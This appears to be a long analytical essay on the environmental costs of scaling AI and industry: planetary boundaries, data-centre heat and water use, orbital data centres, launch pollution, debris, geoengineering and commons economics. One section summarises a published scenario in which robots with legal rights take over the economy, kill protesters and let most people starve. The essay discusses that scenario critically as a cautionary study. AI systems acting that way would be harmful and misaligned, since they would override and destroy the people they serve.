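Clean power would solve much of the carbon problem and leave other kinds of damage. The planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009, is an attempt to list them. It covers nine processes that kept the Earth fairly stable over the past 11,000 years or so, and sets a limit for each. O'Neill and colleagues report that people have now crossed seven of the nine. Ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025. (The tenth boundary that Zhu and Zhu propose for AI and its heat is not part of the framework.)

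| Process | Proposed limit | Crossed? | Pressure from industrial growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 350 parts per million of CO₂ and 1 W/m² of forcing | Yes | Greenhouse gases, added heat, dark panels |
| Living nature | Extinctions at most ten times the natural rate | Yes | Mines, factories and solar farms on wild land |
| Land use | 75% of original forest still standing | Yes | Clearing for energy, mines and displaced farms |
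| Fresh water | Few regions with unusually wet or dry rivers and soils | Yes | Cooling, mining and chipmaking |
| Nitrogen and phosphorus | Caps on how much enters soil and water | Yes | Mainly fertiliser |
| New substances | No release without adequate testing | Yes | Plastics, solvents, coolants and other synthetic chemicals |
| Ocean acidification | At least 80% of the original carbonate saturation | Yes | Carbon dioxide |
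| Haze | A cap on the difference between the hemispheres | No | Smoke and sulphur |
| Ozone layer | Less than 5% loss | No | Nitrous oxide, rocket exhaust |

The framework's limits are partly matters of judgement, set where the risk begins to rise. Crossing one is therefore a warning of danger, but it gives little information about when anything might collapse. The forcing in 2025, for example, was 3.10 W/m², already three times the climate limit.

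At its present size, the economy has already crossed seven limits. If production grew tenfold, each unit would have to do a tenth of today's damage just to keep the total where it is, and if it grew a thousandfold, a thousandth. O'Neill and colleagues think the scale of production would outweigh any likely gains in efficiency. They favour an economy that stops aiming for growth, so their conclusion is unsurprising, but the arithmetic does not depend on their politics. Solar and fusion power could come close to a thousandfold cut in carbon per unit of energy, once the factories that make the equipment also stop burning fuel, but no comparable cut is in sight for the damage from mining or land use.

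### Seawater, fresh water and chemicals

The sea absorbs about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people emit. The gas reacts with water to form carbonic acid, which releases hydrogen ions, and these bind to the carbonate that corals, oysters and some plankton need for their shells and skeletons. The pH of surface water has fallen by a little over 0.1 since the industrial revolution, which on a logarithmic scale means about 30% more hydrogen ions. Burning all proven fossil reserves would lower the pH by roughly another 0.15. An economy running on fusion would avoid this acidification, but its waste heat would still warm the water, which kills coral and leaves less oxygen for fish.

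Fresh water is a local problem at present. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025) estimates that AI used between 312.5 and 764.6 billion litres in 2025. The upper figure is about 0.02% of the fresh water that people take from rivers, lakes and wells, but a data centre can still matter a great deal to a town that relies on the same small river. *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom* (Marshall, 2025) reports a projection from a Cornell-led study that US data centres will strain water supplies significantly by the end of the decade.

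Fresh water could not cool a much larger industry. Evaporating a litre removes about 2.4 million joules. If machines running at 660 TW, the heat allowance for 1 °C of extra warming, shed all their heat this way, they would evaporate about 8,500 cubic kilometres a year, twice as much fresh water as people now withdraw for every purpose. The vapour would fall again as rain, mostly somewhere else. Industry could use seawater or air instead, with some extra energy use and limits on location, so a shortage of fresh water would restrict where machines could be built more than how many.

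Chipmaking also releases some of the strongest greenhouse gases known. Manufacturers use fluorinated gases to etch patterns into silicon and to clean the chambers afterwards. Over a century, a tonne of carbon tetrafluoride traps about 7,400 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of nitrogen trifluoride about 17,000 times as much. Carbon tetrafluoride lasts for some 50,000 years, so any that escapes is permanent on a human timescale. Factories can destroy most of the gas before it leaves the chimney. But if a tenth escaped today and chip production grew a thousandfold, the leak would have to shrink to one part in ten thousand to keep emissions level. That may be achievable, since manufacturers could also switch to other gases, but it would cost them money and mostly benefit other people.

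These gases contain no chlorine or bromine and hardly affect the ozone layer. Nitrous oxide, which some chip processes use, does destroy ozone, though farms emit far more of it. If industry expanded into orbit, rocket soot and metals from burning satellites could add to the damage. Other synthetic chemicals are harder to assess because industry introduces them faster than anyone tests them. If AI systems designed new materials at high speed, more of them would go untested unless somebody also automated the testing.

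### Warming around data centres

Some harm stays close to its source. In 2026 a team led by computer scientists at Cambridge used NASA satellite data to study land temperatures around more than 6,000 data centres from 2004 to 2024. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers are so hot their ‘heat island’ effect is raising temperatures*, reports that the surrounding areas warmed by about 2 °C on average and by up to 9 °C in some cases. The researchers calculated that people could feel the effect about 10 km away and that up to 343 million people live within reach of it.

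The main objection to this method is that the satellites measure the temperature of the ground and roofs, which can differ greatly from air temperature. A dark roof or a car park gets much hotter in the sun than the field it replaced, whatever the site is used for. Data centres also tend to go up where towns are growing, so the data would include warming from new roads and warehouses nearby.

The computers are very unlikely to have caused most of the warming, because they release too little heat. The world's data centres use 0.055 TW, or about 9 megawatts for each of 6,000 sites. Spread over a circle with a radius of 10 km, that is 0.03 W/m², less than the average for all human energy use over the whole Earth, including the oceans. Spread over a radius of 1 km, it is about 3 W/m², as in an ordinary suburb, which might warm the air slightly on a still night. The largest new sites draw a gigawatt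 or more and could have a real effect on their neighbours. Measuring air temperature before and after a site opens, or comparing the site with a new warehouse of the same size, would show how large that effect is.

Even on the Cambridge team's figures, the warming fades within about 10 km. An owner could buy the land around the site or build far from any town, and nobody else would notice the heat. The noise of the cooling fans, which Rogelberg also mentions, is also local. The carbon dioxide from the building's power supply, however, spreads worldwide.

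### Starvation without intent

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, computer scientist Andrew Critch and mathematician Jacob Tsimerman (2025) describe how several of these pressures could kill nearly everyone even though nobody wanted that. They sort catastrophes of this scale by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and present their stories as possibilities that people can still prevent.

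In the unintentional case, language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. Many people come to see robots as friends, some countries grant them legal rights, and AI systems begin to hold political office. In 2030 fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon make and buy most of the world's goods, trading mainly with one another, and few people have anything left to sell. Covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure then pays better than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines increases in some regions. People protest, but they have no economic or political power. Machines kill the violent protesters "as pests", and most of the rest of the population starves within a few years.

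The killing of protesters fits badly with the label "unintentional", but the starvation does not depend on it.

The step from farmland to solar panels has the best support. A solar farm with an average output of 8 W/m² produces about 700 megawatt-hours per hectare in a year, worth around $20,000 at three cents a kilowatt-hour. A hectare of wheat rarely brings in more than $2,000. Panels cost more to install than wheat does to plant, but landowners in many countries already earn more by leasing fields to solar companies than to farmers. Limited demand for electricity protects the fields today, but an economy of machines could remove that limit. Dense panels on all the world's cropland, some 16 million square kilometres, would supply about 640 TW, which is only five doublings from today's energy use. The heat they added would warm the Earth by about 0.6 °C, so in this scenario people would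 run out of food while the climate was still tolerable.

Deserts have more sun and cheaper land, and panels can float at sea, so machines would not necessarily use farmland first. But farmland is flat and usually close to roads and power lines, so some of it would be attractive early on.

Machines tolerate some pollutants better than people do. A robot does not get cancer or asthma, and carbon monoxide does not harm it. But sulphurous air corrodes electrical contacts and dust ruins chip production, so machine owners would have their own reasons to limit some pollutants. Those reasons would not extend to poisons that affect only living things.

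The social steps are mostly assumptions. Language models already handle a great deal of business correspondence, as they do in the story's version of 2026. Robots are well behind the story's schedule, since fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed in 2025. It is still unclear whether machines could do nearly all work, which is also the open question in the dispute over a thousandfold rise in energy use. Critch and Tsimerman also assume that governments grant robots legal rights and then let most people lose their incomes. As farmland shrank, food prices would rise, and people with money would pay enough to keep some fields in use. Starvation therefore requires most people to have lost their income, land and influence over governments before the fields disappear. If taxes on a vastly larger economy made everyone rich, as Shulman expects, the story would end well before anyone went hungry.

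The size of the economy does not rule out the darker assumption. Ireland exported grain during the famine of the 1840s because buyers abroad could pay for it and many of the hungry could not. In a machine economy, the rival buyers would want the land itself. A family that owned its farm and could defend its title could not be outbid, but its crops would still depend on rain and air that everyone else's machines were changing.

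## Moving industry into space and cooling the Earth on purpose

Industry would heat the Earth less if its computers used less energy per calculation or its machines ran in space. Reflecting sunlight away from the planet could also offset industry's heat. All of this is physically possible, but more efficient chips may not reduce total energy use, and the other two methods would affect people who had no part in choosing them.

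### The least heat a computer can release

A computer has to release heat when it erases information. A bit can be 0 or 1 before the computer resets it but only 0 afterwards, so one of its two possible states has disappeared. Thermodynamics allows this only if the surroundings become more disordered, which they do by taking up heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum in 1961:

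E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature (300 K) the Landauer bound is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit.

Present chips release far more heat than the minimum for erasing a bit. A modern rack of AI chips does about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second on 120 kilowatts, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026). That is 2.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation, or about 80 million times the minimum for one bit. But each operation passes through perhaps a thousand logic gates, most of which erase about a bit, so the chips release roughly 80,000 times the minimum for the work they do. Chips will probably never reach this minimum, because the random motion of atoms would drown out such weak signals. If they stopped at a hundred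 times the minimum, the amount of computing could still double nine or ten times without releasing more heat.

Colder chips would not reduce waste heat on Earth. The bound is ten times lower at 30 K, but a refrigerator needs at least nine joules of work to move one joule of heat from 30 K to room temperature. The surroundings then receive at least ten joules, which cancels the saving.

Reversible computing avoids the bound by not erasing anything. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and produces one, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A reversible gate has as many output bits as input bits, and its inputs can always be worked out from its outputs. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that such gates can carry out any computation. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until its memory is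 blank again.

Electrical resistance would still produce some heat, but less if the chip ran slowly. At half the speed, each operation releases about half the heat, but the owner needs twice as many chips to do the same work. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the five-year cost of a large data centre on the ground. At today's prices, owners would have little reason to slow their chips down unless somebody enforced a limit on heat.

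### Why better chips may use more energy

More efficient chips could increase total energy use, just as more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal by 1865, when the economist William Stanley Jevons described this rebound effect. Forethought estimates that the work chips do per watt rises five- to tenfold every few years, yet Van Berkel finds that the power needed to train the largest AI models has been growing 2.2-fold a year.

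The effect is even more direct where companies are short of electricity. A data centre with a one-gigawatt grid connection can draw a gigawatt whatever chips it contains. If its owner installs chips that are twice as efficient, it does twice as much computing and releases the same heat.

AI could also save energy elsewhere. Zhu and Zhu give the example of planning routes for the world's 40,000 or so large cargo ships, which takes very little electricity compared with the fuel it could save. They expect such savings to exceed AI's own energy use until automated industry grows enough to outweigh them. They give no data for the turning points in their graphs, but the basic argument is sound. AI cannot save more than the 20 TW that people now use, which is 3% of the heat allowance for 1 °C of extra warming, while the growth of industry has no such limit.

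Better chips also can't reduce the heat from heavy industry. Melting a tonne of steel, for example, takes over a billion joules.

### Cooling a terawatt in space

Machines in space have no air or water to carry their heat away, so they have to radiate it. An ideal black surface at 300 K radiates σT<sup>4</sup>, or 459 W/m². One terawatt of computing would therefore need

10<sup>12</sup> W ÷ 459 W/m² = 2.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> m²

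of radiating surface, which is about 2,200 square kilometres. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so the panels would cover about 1,100 square kilometres, roughly the land area of Hong Kong. The solar panels would be bigger still. Van Berkel assumes that they deliver 400 W/m², which comes to 2,500 square kilometres for a terawatt.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square metre of panel | Panel area for 1 TW |
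|---|---|---|
| 27 °C, ideal surface | 919 W | 1,090 km² |
| 20 °C, with absorbed heat | 633 W | 1,580 km² |
| 40 °C, with absorbed heat | 866 W | 1,150 km² |
| 80 °C, with absorbed heat | 1,485 W | 670 km² |

The last three rows use Forethought's figures, which subtract the heat the panel absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. Forethought underestimates the heat from the Earth because it assumes that white paint reflects infrared as well as it reflects sunlight. Correcting this lowers the figure at 20 °C by about 8%, but an operator could more than make up the loss by turning the panel edge-on to the Sun.

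Hotter radiators can be much smaller, but the chips limit how hot the radiators can run. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX plans to build data centres in orbit, has said that AI chips are designed for 370 K (97 °C), and van Berkel uses this temperature to estimate radiator size. Forethought reports that modern chips slow down at around 85 °C, which limits the coolant to about 40–60 °C.

Forethought concludes that cooling orbital data centres is a modest problem. Radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, and new carbon-fibre radiators might shed 175 to 360. These lighter radiators would make up 2 to 5% of the cost of an orbital data centre, but nobody has yet flown them at this scale.

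### How much of the heat reaches the Earth

Companies mostly plan to use low orbits that follow the line between day and night, where satellites get almost constant sunlight. Machines there would still heat the Earth. Forethought estimates that the Earth fills about a quarter of a radiator's view, so about a quarter of the radiator's heat reaches the planet.

The solar panels add to this, because they absorb several times as much sunlight as they turn into electricity and radiate the rest. For each terawatt of computing, panels with an efficiency of 20 to 30% would absorb 3 to 4.5 TW of sunlight, nearly all of which would otherwise have missed the Earth. All that energy leaves the satellites as infrared radiation. If a quarter of it reaches the Earth, it adds 0.8 to 1.1 TW of heat, about as much as the same computers would add if they ran on solar panels in a bright desert. The upper atmosphere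 would absorb some of this heat and easily radiate it away, so the surface would warm less than if it absorbed the full amount.

Higher orbits solve this problem. From geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, less than 1% of the heat would reach the Earth. But rockets use more fuel to get there, and signals take longer to travel to the ground and back.

### What Forethought expects

Constant sunlight is the main economic attraction of space. Forethought estimates that a solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, and it needs almost no batteries. Whether this pays depends mostly on the launch cost, which was about $1,500 per kilogram in May 2026.

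| Launch cost per kilogram | Result, by Forethought's estimates | Flights per Starship |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | Solar power in orbit costs the same as off-grid power on Earth | Only the booster flies again |
| $100 | A whole data centre costs about the same as one on Earth | About 10 |
| $50 | A whole data centre costs about a fifth less | About 25 |

Forethought regards Starship, SpaceX's new heavy rocket, as the only rocket likely to reach these prices soon. The last two rows also assume lighter servers. Google's own plans make sense only if launch costs fall below $200 per kilogram by 2035, according to Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound*.

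Nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit. Forethought expects about 9% of the computing capacity to fail each year, which leaves 62% after five years. To compensate, it adds 38% to the cost of launch and other hardware. That addition may be too high, because on average only about a fifth of the capacity would be missing over the five years, and about 25% more hardware would make up for it. But the failure rate comes from chips on the ground, and radiation or repeated heating and cooling could raise it in orbit.

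Forethought concludes that orbital data centres probably won't provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but could account for much or even most of the new capacity built in the 2030s. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts of computing during 2031. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running by the end of 2030. Neither scenario includes AI that transforms the economy, the case in which waste heat would matter most.

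Van Berkel is more doubtful about training large models in orbit. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and laser links between satellites carry far less data than the cables in a data centre. Answering users' questions needs much less communication between chips, so it would suit satellites better.

### Rockets and permits in 2026

Starship has progressed since Forethought's assessment. It first reached orbit in September 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Starship just reached orbit for the 1st time*). On November 14, SpaceX's launch tower caught a returning upper stage for the first time, after a 22.5-hour flight (Aviation Week, 2026, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*). Musk intends to put that stage on display (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'*), so SpaceX still has to fly an upper stage twice. Reaching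 a launch cost of $100 per kilogram would take about ten flights per upper stage.

Google launched a test satellite on October 1 as part of Project Suncatcher, its research programme on computing in space. The satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips to test how radiation and extreme temperatures affect them (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). The experiments will last a year, according to *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

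SpaceX's plans are much larger. On November 25 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed it to launch up to a million data-centre satellites for a project called Starmind. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports loose deadlines of one satellite by 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km.

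SpaceX puts the area of each satellite at 800 square metres. If most of that is solar panel, a million satellites would produce about 0.16 to 0.32 TW, three to six times what all the world's data centres use today. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX's application, which calls the project a first step towards a "Kardashev II" civilisation, one that uses all the Sun's power. The Sun's total output is about two billion times what reaches the Earth, so an industry that could spread through the solar system would have plenty of room to grow.

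Musk's stated goal is to launch a million tonnes of satellites from Earth each year, which he says would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually. That would take about 6,700 Starship flights a year, and American regulators currently allow 145. If each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would level off at half a terawatt. Machines releasing 660 terawatts on the ground would use up the heat allowance for 1 °C of warming. Maintaining a fleet of that power in orbit would take about 24,000 launches a day. Industry on that scale would have to make its equipment from material mined on the Moon or asteroids, which could delay its growth.

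Zhu and Zhu point out that rocket launches also release heat. A Starship carries about a thousand tonnes of methane and 150 tonnes of cargo, so putting each kilogram in orbit releases about 330 million joules. At the satellite weights that Musk and Forethought assume, this equals the energy the satellites' computers use in one to six months, which is small compared with what they use over five years.

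### Soot, metals and ozone

Orbital data centres could reduce carbon emissions. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates that putting a very light 2-kilowatt computer into orbit with Starship would emit about 330 kg of carbon dioxide, while running it on gas power on the ground emits about 8,000 kg a year. Starcloud, a start-up that plans such data centres, expects a tenth of the emissions of a gas-powered site. But researchers at Saarland University found that emissions would be ten times higher than on the ground, according to Scientific American. Most of the increase comes from rocket stages and hardware burning up in the atmosphere, which simpler comparisons leave out. Forethought thinks an orbital data centre would be cleaner than a gas-powered one on the ground, but not as clean as one on the ground running entirely on renewable power.

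Rocket exhaust can affect the climate far more per tonne than pollution released at the surface. Kerosene rockets leave soot in the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it but reduces the sunlight reaching the air below. Barker, Marais and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Radiative Forcing and Ozone Depletion of a Decade of Satellite Megaconstellation Missions* that a tonne of rocket soot causes more than 500 times the immediate forcing of a tonne of soot from the ground. By 2029, the immediate forcing from all rockets would be +0.0065 W/m², changing to −0.0064 W/m² once the stratosphere had warmed. The 2029 estimate is probably low, because launches in 2023 and 2024 grew faster than the team had assumed, according to Gizmodo's *The Satellite Industry Boom Is Driving an Untested Geoengineering Experiment, Scientists Warn*.

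Vliex, van 't Hoff and Dedoussi (2026), in *The Role of Propellant Type, Re-Entry, and Plume Reactions*, applied the same atmospheric model to 2022's rocket launches and found a forcing of +0.0041 W/m². They also allowed for the warming of the stratosphere, so the two teams disagree about whether rockets cool or warm the Earth. Either effect is about 0.1–0.2% of the total human forcing.

This forcing could become much larger. Launching Musk's million tonnes a year would burn about 30 million tonnes of propellant, nearly 500 times as much as all rockets burned in 2022. If each tonne had the same effect, the forcing would be about 2 W/m². Starship's methane produces less soot than kerosene, but Vliex and colleagues had to leave out the one methane rocket launched in 2022 because nobody had measured or estimated its emissions. Even if methane were a hundred times cleaner, the forcing would be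 0.02 W/m², while the half terawatt of computing that these launches could sustain would add only about 0.001 W/m² of heat if it stayed on the ground. At this stage, the climate case for moving computers to orbit rests on avoiding carbon emissions, because the saving in heat is too small to matter.

Satellites also pollute the atmosphere when they re-enter it. *Optical and Radar Observations of the February 2025 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Re-entry* (2026) reports that about 1,590 tonnes of spacecraft entered the atmosphere in 2024. Their aluminium turns into fine oxide particles. Barker, Marais and McDowell estimate that re-entries released about 960 tonnes of aluminium oxide in 2022, seven times the natural amount from meteors. Van Berkel describes a simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in which 10,000 tonnes of material burn up each year. The particles gather 10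 to 30 km up, away from the tropics, and temperatures high in the atmosphere change by up to 1.5 °C. The simulated ozone hole also weakens, so not every effect is harmful, but Musk's goal is at least a hundred times as much material.

The friction of re-entry also heats the air enough to make nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. Vliex and colleagues blame these for 88% of the ozone loss from spaceflight in 2022, whereas Barker and colleagues mostly blame chlorine from solid-fuel boosters. Both put the total loss at a few hundredths of 1% or less. Vliex and colleagues assume that nearly 5,000 tonnes re-entered, including rocket stages. If a million tonnes of satellites came down each year and the loss grew in proportion, it would reach about 5% of the ozone layer, the limit in the planetary boundaries framework. This estimate is crude because we don't know exactly how much nitrogen oxide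 a burning satellite makes.

### Debris and crowded orbits

*Space Sustainability* (2026) describes a paradox in which satellites launched to protect the Earth pollute its air when they burn up. The paper suggests that an economist might accept the pollution if the satellites' services were worth more than the damage. Operators could instead leave old satellites in space, but that would add to the debris there.

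Debris can multiply without any further launches. When two satellites collide, they break into thousands of fragments that can hit other satellites. Only the thin air at these heights removes the fragments, and it does so slowly. If collisions create fragments faster than the air removes them, the debris keeps growing. In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, Lewis (2026) calculated how many satellites each of 16 existing or planned constellations could contain before this happened. Even though the model starts with empty orbits and assumes that working satellites steer around one another, nine of the constellations may exceed a critical size. For six of those nine, including Starmind, the debris would eventually grow without limit.

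The model gives no date for this, and growth without limit could still be very slow. Forethought is less worried. SpaceX's internet satellites have flown for some 27,000 satellite-years without a confirmed failure from debris, and they make over 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year. But only about 15,000 working satellites are in low orbit today. A million satellites in the same orbits would be about 65 times as many and would come close to one another about 4,000 times as often, so the present record is weak evidence of how safe they would be.

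The satellites also need to steer to avoid collisions. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) proposes a "CRASH Clock", which measures how soon a collision would be likely if they could not steer, for instance during a severe solar storm. The paper suggests treating any value under 1.4 days as dangerous, because the chance of a possible collision within 24 hours would then be at least 50%.

Regulators usually judge satellites one at a time, which hides the combined risk. NASA, for example, requires that a falling object have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing anyone. A fleet of a million satellites that each lasted five years would drop 200,000 a year, and if every one only just met the rule, about 20 people a year would be injured or killed. The real number should be much lower if the satellites burn up completely, but burning up puts more metal into the air. The FCC ruled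 that the environmental effects of Starmind were outside its jurisdiction.

### Reflecting sunlight

Volcanoes show that particles in the stratosphere can cool the planet. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which formed tiny droplets of sulphuric acid. These reflected enough sunlight to cause a peak forcing of about −3 W/m², and the Earth cooled by about 0.5 °C for a year or two.

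Aircraft could do the same on purpose, but they would have to keep flying because the droplets fall out within a year or two. Each extra tonne of sulphur also cools less than the last, because adding more makes bigger droplets, which reflect less light per tonne and fall faster. In 2015 the climate scientists Ulrike Niemeier and Claudia Timmreck calculated that, if greenhouse gas emissions stayed very high, holding temperatures at their 2020 level until 2100 would take about 45 million tonnes of sulphur a year, the amount from six Pinatubo eruptions. That would offset roughly 5.5 W/m².

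A sunshade would block sunlight before it reached the Earth. The best place for it is near a point 1.5 million km from the Earth, where the gravity of the Sun and the Earth keeps an object between them. In 2006, the astronomer Roger Angel proposed putting trillions of thin, transparent discs there, each weighing about a gram, to divert 1.8% of the sunlight heading for the Earth. Together, the discs would weigh about 20 million tonnes and cover 4.5 million square kilometres.

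| Method | Forcing it could offset | Added heat it could balance | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur aerosols | 5.5 W/m² | 2,800 TW | 90 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year |
| Sunshade blocking 1.8% | 4.3 W/m² | 2,200 TW | 20 million tonnes in space |
| Sunshade blocking 10% | 24 W/m² | 12,000 TW | 110 million tonnes in space |

These figures don't include any cooling to offset greenhouse gases. Offsetting today's human forcing of 3.10 W/m² as well would use more than half of the cooling from aerosols. The last row matches the runaway threshold in the model of Leconte and colleagues, so a big enough sunshade could in principle keep the Earth at its present temperature with 600 times today's energy use. But plants and solar panels would get 10% less light, which would not affect fusion reactors.

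Dimming the Sun does not remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic. In climate models that use dimming to offset warming from carbon dioxide, the average temperature returns to normal, but rainfall drops by a few per cent because less sunlight evaporates less water. Offsetting waste heat might change total rainfall less, since the heat would replace some of the missing sunlight. But the heat would be concentrated around machines, while the dimming would affect the whole planet. Many parts of the ocean would lose sunlight and gain little heat, which would probably shift winds and rain.

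Another danger is that the cooling might stop suddenly. If a war or an economic collapse ended the flights, the droplets would be gone within about two years. With 5 W/m² of heat no longer offset, the upper ocean could at first warm by up to about 0.5 °C a year, far too fast for most ecosystems to adapt. Unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air after emissions end, waste heat could be stopped at once by switching off the machines, but only if their owners agreed.

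### One setting for the whole planet

Nobody can cool just their own land this way. Winds carry stratospheric particles around the world within weeks, and a sunshade dims every country at once. Releasing the particles over only one hemisphere would still affect the other, and could do more harm than releasing them over both. Cooling the north pushes the tropical rains southwards, which is why several large northern eruptions in the past century were soon followed by severe droughts in the Sahel.

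Published estimates put the cost of cooling the Earth with aerosols at around $20 billion a year for each degree. That is less than a twentieth of what the largest technology companies invested in 2025, so cost would not stop a determined actor. Such an actor could also start without the whole world's consent. The American start-up Make Sunsets began releasing tiny amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons in 2022, and Mexico announced a ban only after learning that some of the releases had taken place there.

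The economist Martin Weitzman called the result a "free-driver" problem. If cooling is cheap, whoever wants the most of it can set the temperature for everyone, and people who prefer a warmer world can only object or try to undo it. A holder with many fusion plants and computers might want much more cooling than its neighbours, because cooling would make room for its waste heat and machines are easier to cool in cold air. A farmer in Canada would have a shorter growing season without getting any of the computing in return.

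Industry in space could also act as a sunshade. If 4.5 million square kilometres of solar panels stood where Angel wanted to put the discs, they would generate about 1,200 TW, sixty times the world's present energy use, and offset about as much warming as a doubling of carbon dioxide causes. Even the lightest panels that Forethought considers would weigh over five billion tonnes in total, so nobody is going to launch them from the Earth. Machines could build them from asteroids, perhaps just for the power. People would then come to depend on the shade, and if the owner later moved the panels closer to the Sun to get more electricity, the Earth would warm by about 3 °C.

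## Whether air, ocean and heat budget can be divided

A company could own a sunshade, but its shade would fall on every country on Earth. Economists describe this kind of problem using two properties of goods. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with bread. It is excludable if an owner can keep other people out, as with a house. Private property works best for goods that are both rival and excludable.

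### Bread, defence and pasture

Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*, notes that the economist Paul Samuelson needed only two and a half pages in 1954 to present a theory of what he called collective consumption goods. If two people share a private good such as bread, their amounts add up to the total:

X = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>

With a collective consumption good, such as national defence, each person gets the whole amount:

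x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> = X

The political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom later treated rivalry and excludability as separate properties that vary by degree, which gives four broad types of good.

| | Easy to keep others out | Hard to keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Private goods: food, clothing | Common-pool resources: fisheries, groundwater |
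| One person's use leaves as much for others | Toll goods: theatres, clubs | Public goods: defence, weather forecasts |

The atmosphere belongs in both boxes on the right. A mild climate is a public good, because a farmer who benefits from it leaves just as much for the neighbours. Room for more heat is a common-pool resource, because under any fixed limit on warming, each terawatt one holder releases reduces what others can release. In Samuelson's notation, two holders' heat releases sum to a total, as amounts of a private good such as bread do (Q = q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub>), but each holder experiences the warming from all of Q.

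In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin explained why people overuse shared resources. A herdsman on an open pasture gains nearly the full value of each extra animal but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing it causes, so every herdsman keeps adding animals until the grass is gone. Fencing the pasture can solve this. Hardin's later article *Tragedy of the Commons* describes satellite photographs from 1974 that showed a dark patch of about 1,000 square kilometres in northern Africa. The patch was a fenced private ranch whose owners grazed a fifth of the land each year and let the rest recover. Outside the fence, nomads' herds had stripped the ground.

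With pollution, people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. Hardin's 1968 examples included waste heat in water. He thought air and water "cannot readily be fenced", so only laws or taxes could protect them. He also argued that private property makes pollution worse, since a factory owner whose land extends to the middle of a stream tends to think he has a right to dirty it.

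People partly determine whether a resource can be fenced off. According to *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022), the Ostroms held that excludability depends on the available technology and institutions. Barbed wire, for example, made it cheap to enclose the American plains. Elinor Ostrom also found many communities that had managed forests, fisheries and irrigation for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. Their members could usually watch and talk to one another, which helps a great deal. In laboratory experiments, anonymous players who could not communicate took too much from a common pool, while players who could talk took less. The world's eight billion people cannot manage the heat budget like a village forest, but only a few holders could ever release enough heat to matter, and they could watch one another.

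### Dividing a thing, a right or a harm

Dividing a resource can mean three different things. Two farmers who split a field divide the resource itself, so if one of them ruins the soil, the other can still grow wheat.

Countries that share a fishery usually divide the right to catch fish. Nobody can say which cod in the North Sea belong to Norway, so governments agree on a total catch and give each country a number of tonnes. A quota protects a country's share much less than a fence protects land, because if one fleet takes double its share, the others keep their quotas on paper but have fewer fish to catch.

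Nobody can physically divide climate damage so that each holder suffers in proportion to what it released. A court could make a polluter pay, but it could not confine the warming to the polluter and spare the neighbours. The same warming also does more damage in some places than in others. A hot summer may ruin a harvest in the Sahel but only raise the cooling bill of a data centre in Norway. Hale (2026), in *'Some places carry the costs and other places capture the benefits'*, reports a similar warning from the United Nations about AI's use of natural resources.

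People can divide the right to release heat into quotas, but they all share the same air and the same warming. Quotas therefore protect small holders only while large holders stay within theirs.

### How far and how fast effects spread

Not everything that industry does to its surroundings is shared this widely. The table sorts the main cases, with approximate times.

| Effect | Who feels it | Time to spread | Time to fade after the source stops |
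|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of farmland | The owner, and buyers of food | Does not spread | Years, if the soil survives |
| Heat around one site | People within about 10 km | Hours | About a day |
| Use or pollution of river water | Everyone downstream | Days to weeks | Weeks, longer for poisons in mud |
| Carbon dioxide | Everyone | Weeks around a hemisphere, a year or two worldwide | Centuries |
| Ozone loss from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | Everyone, most of all near the poles | Several years to reach the ozone layer | 50 to 100 years |
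| Ocean acidity | Everyone who depends on the sea | About a year at the surface, up to 1,000 years in the deep | Thousands of years |
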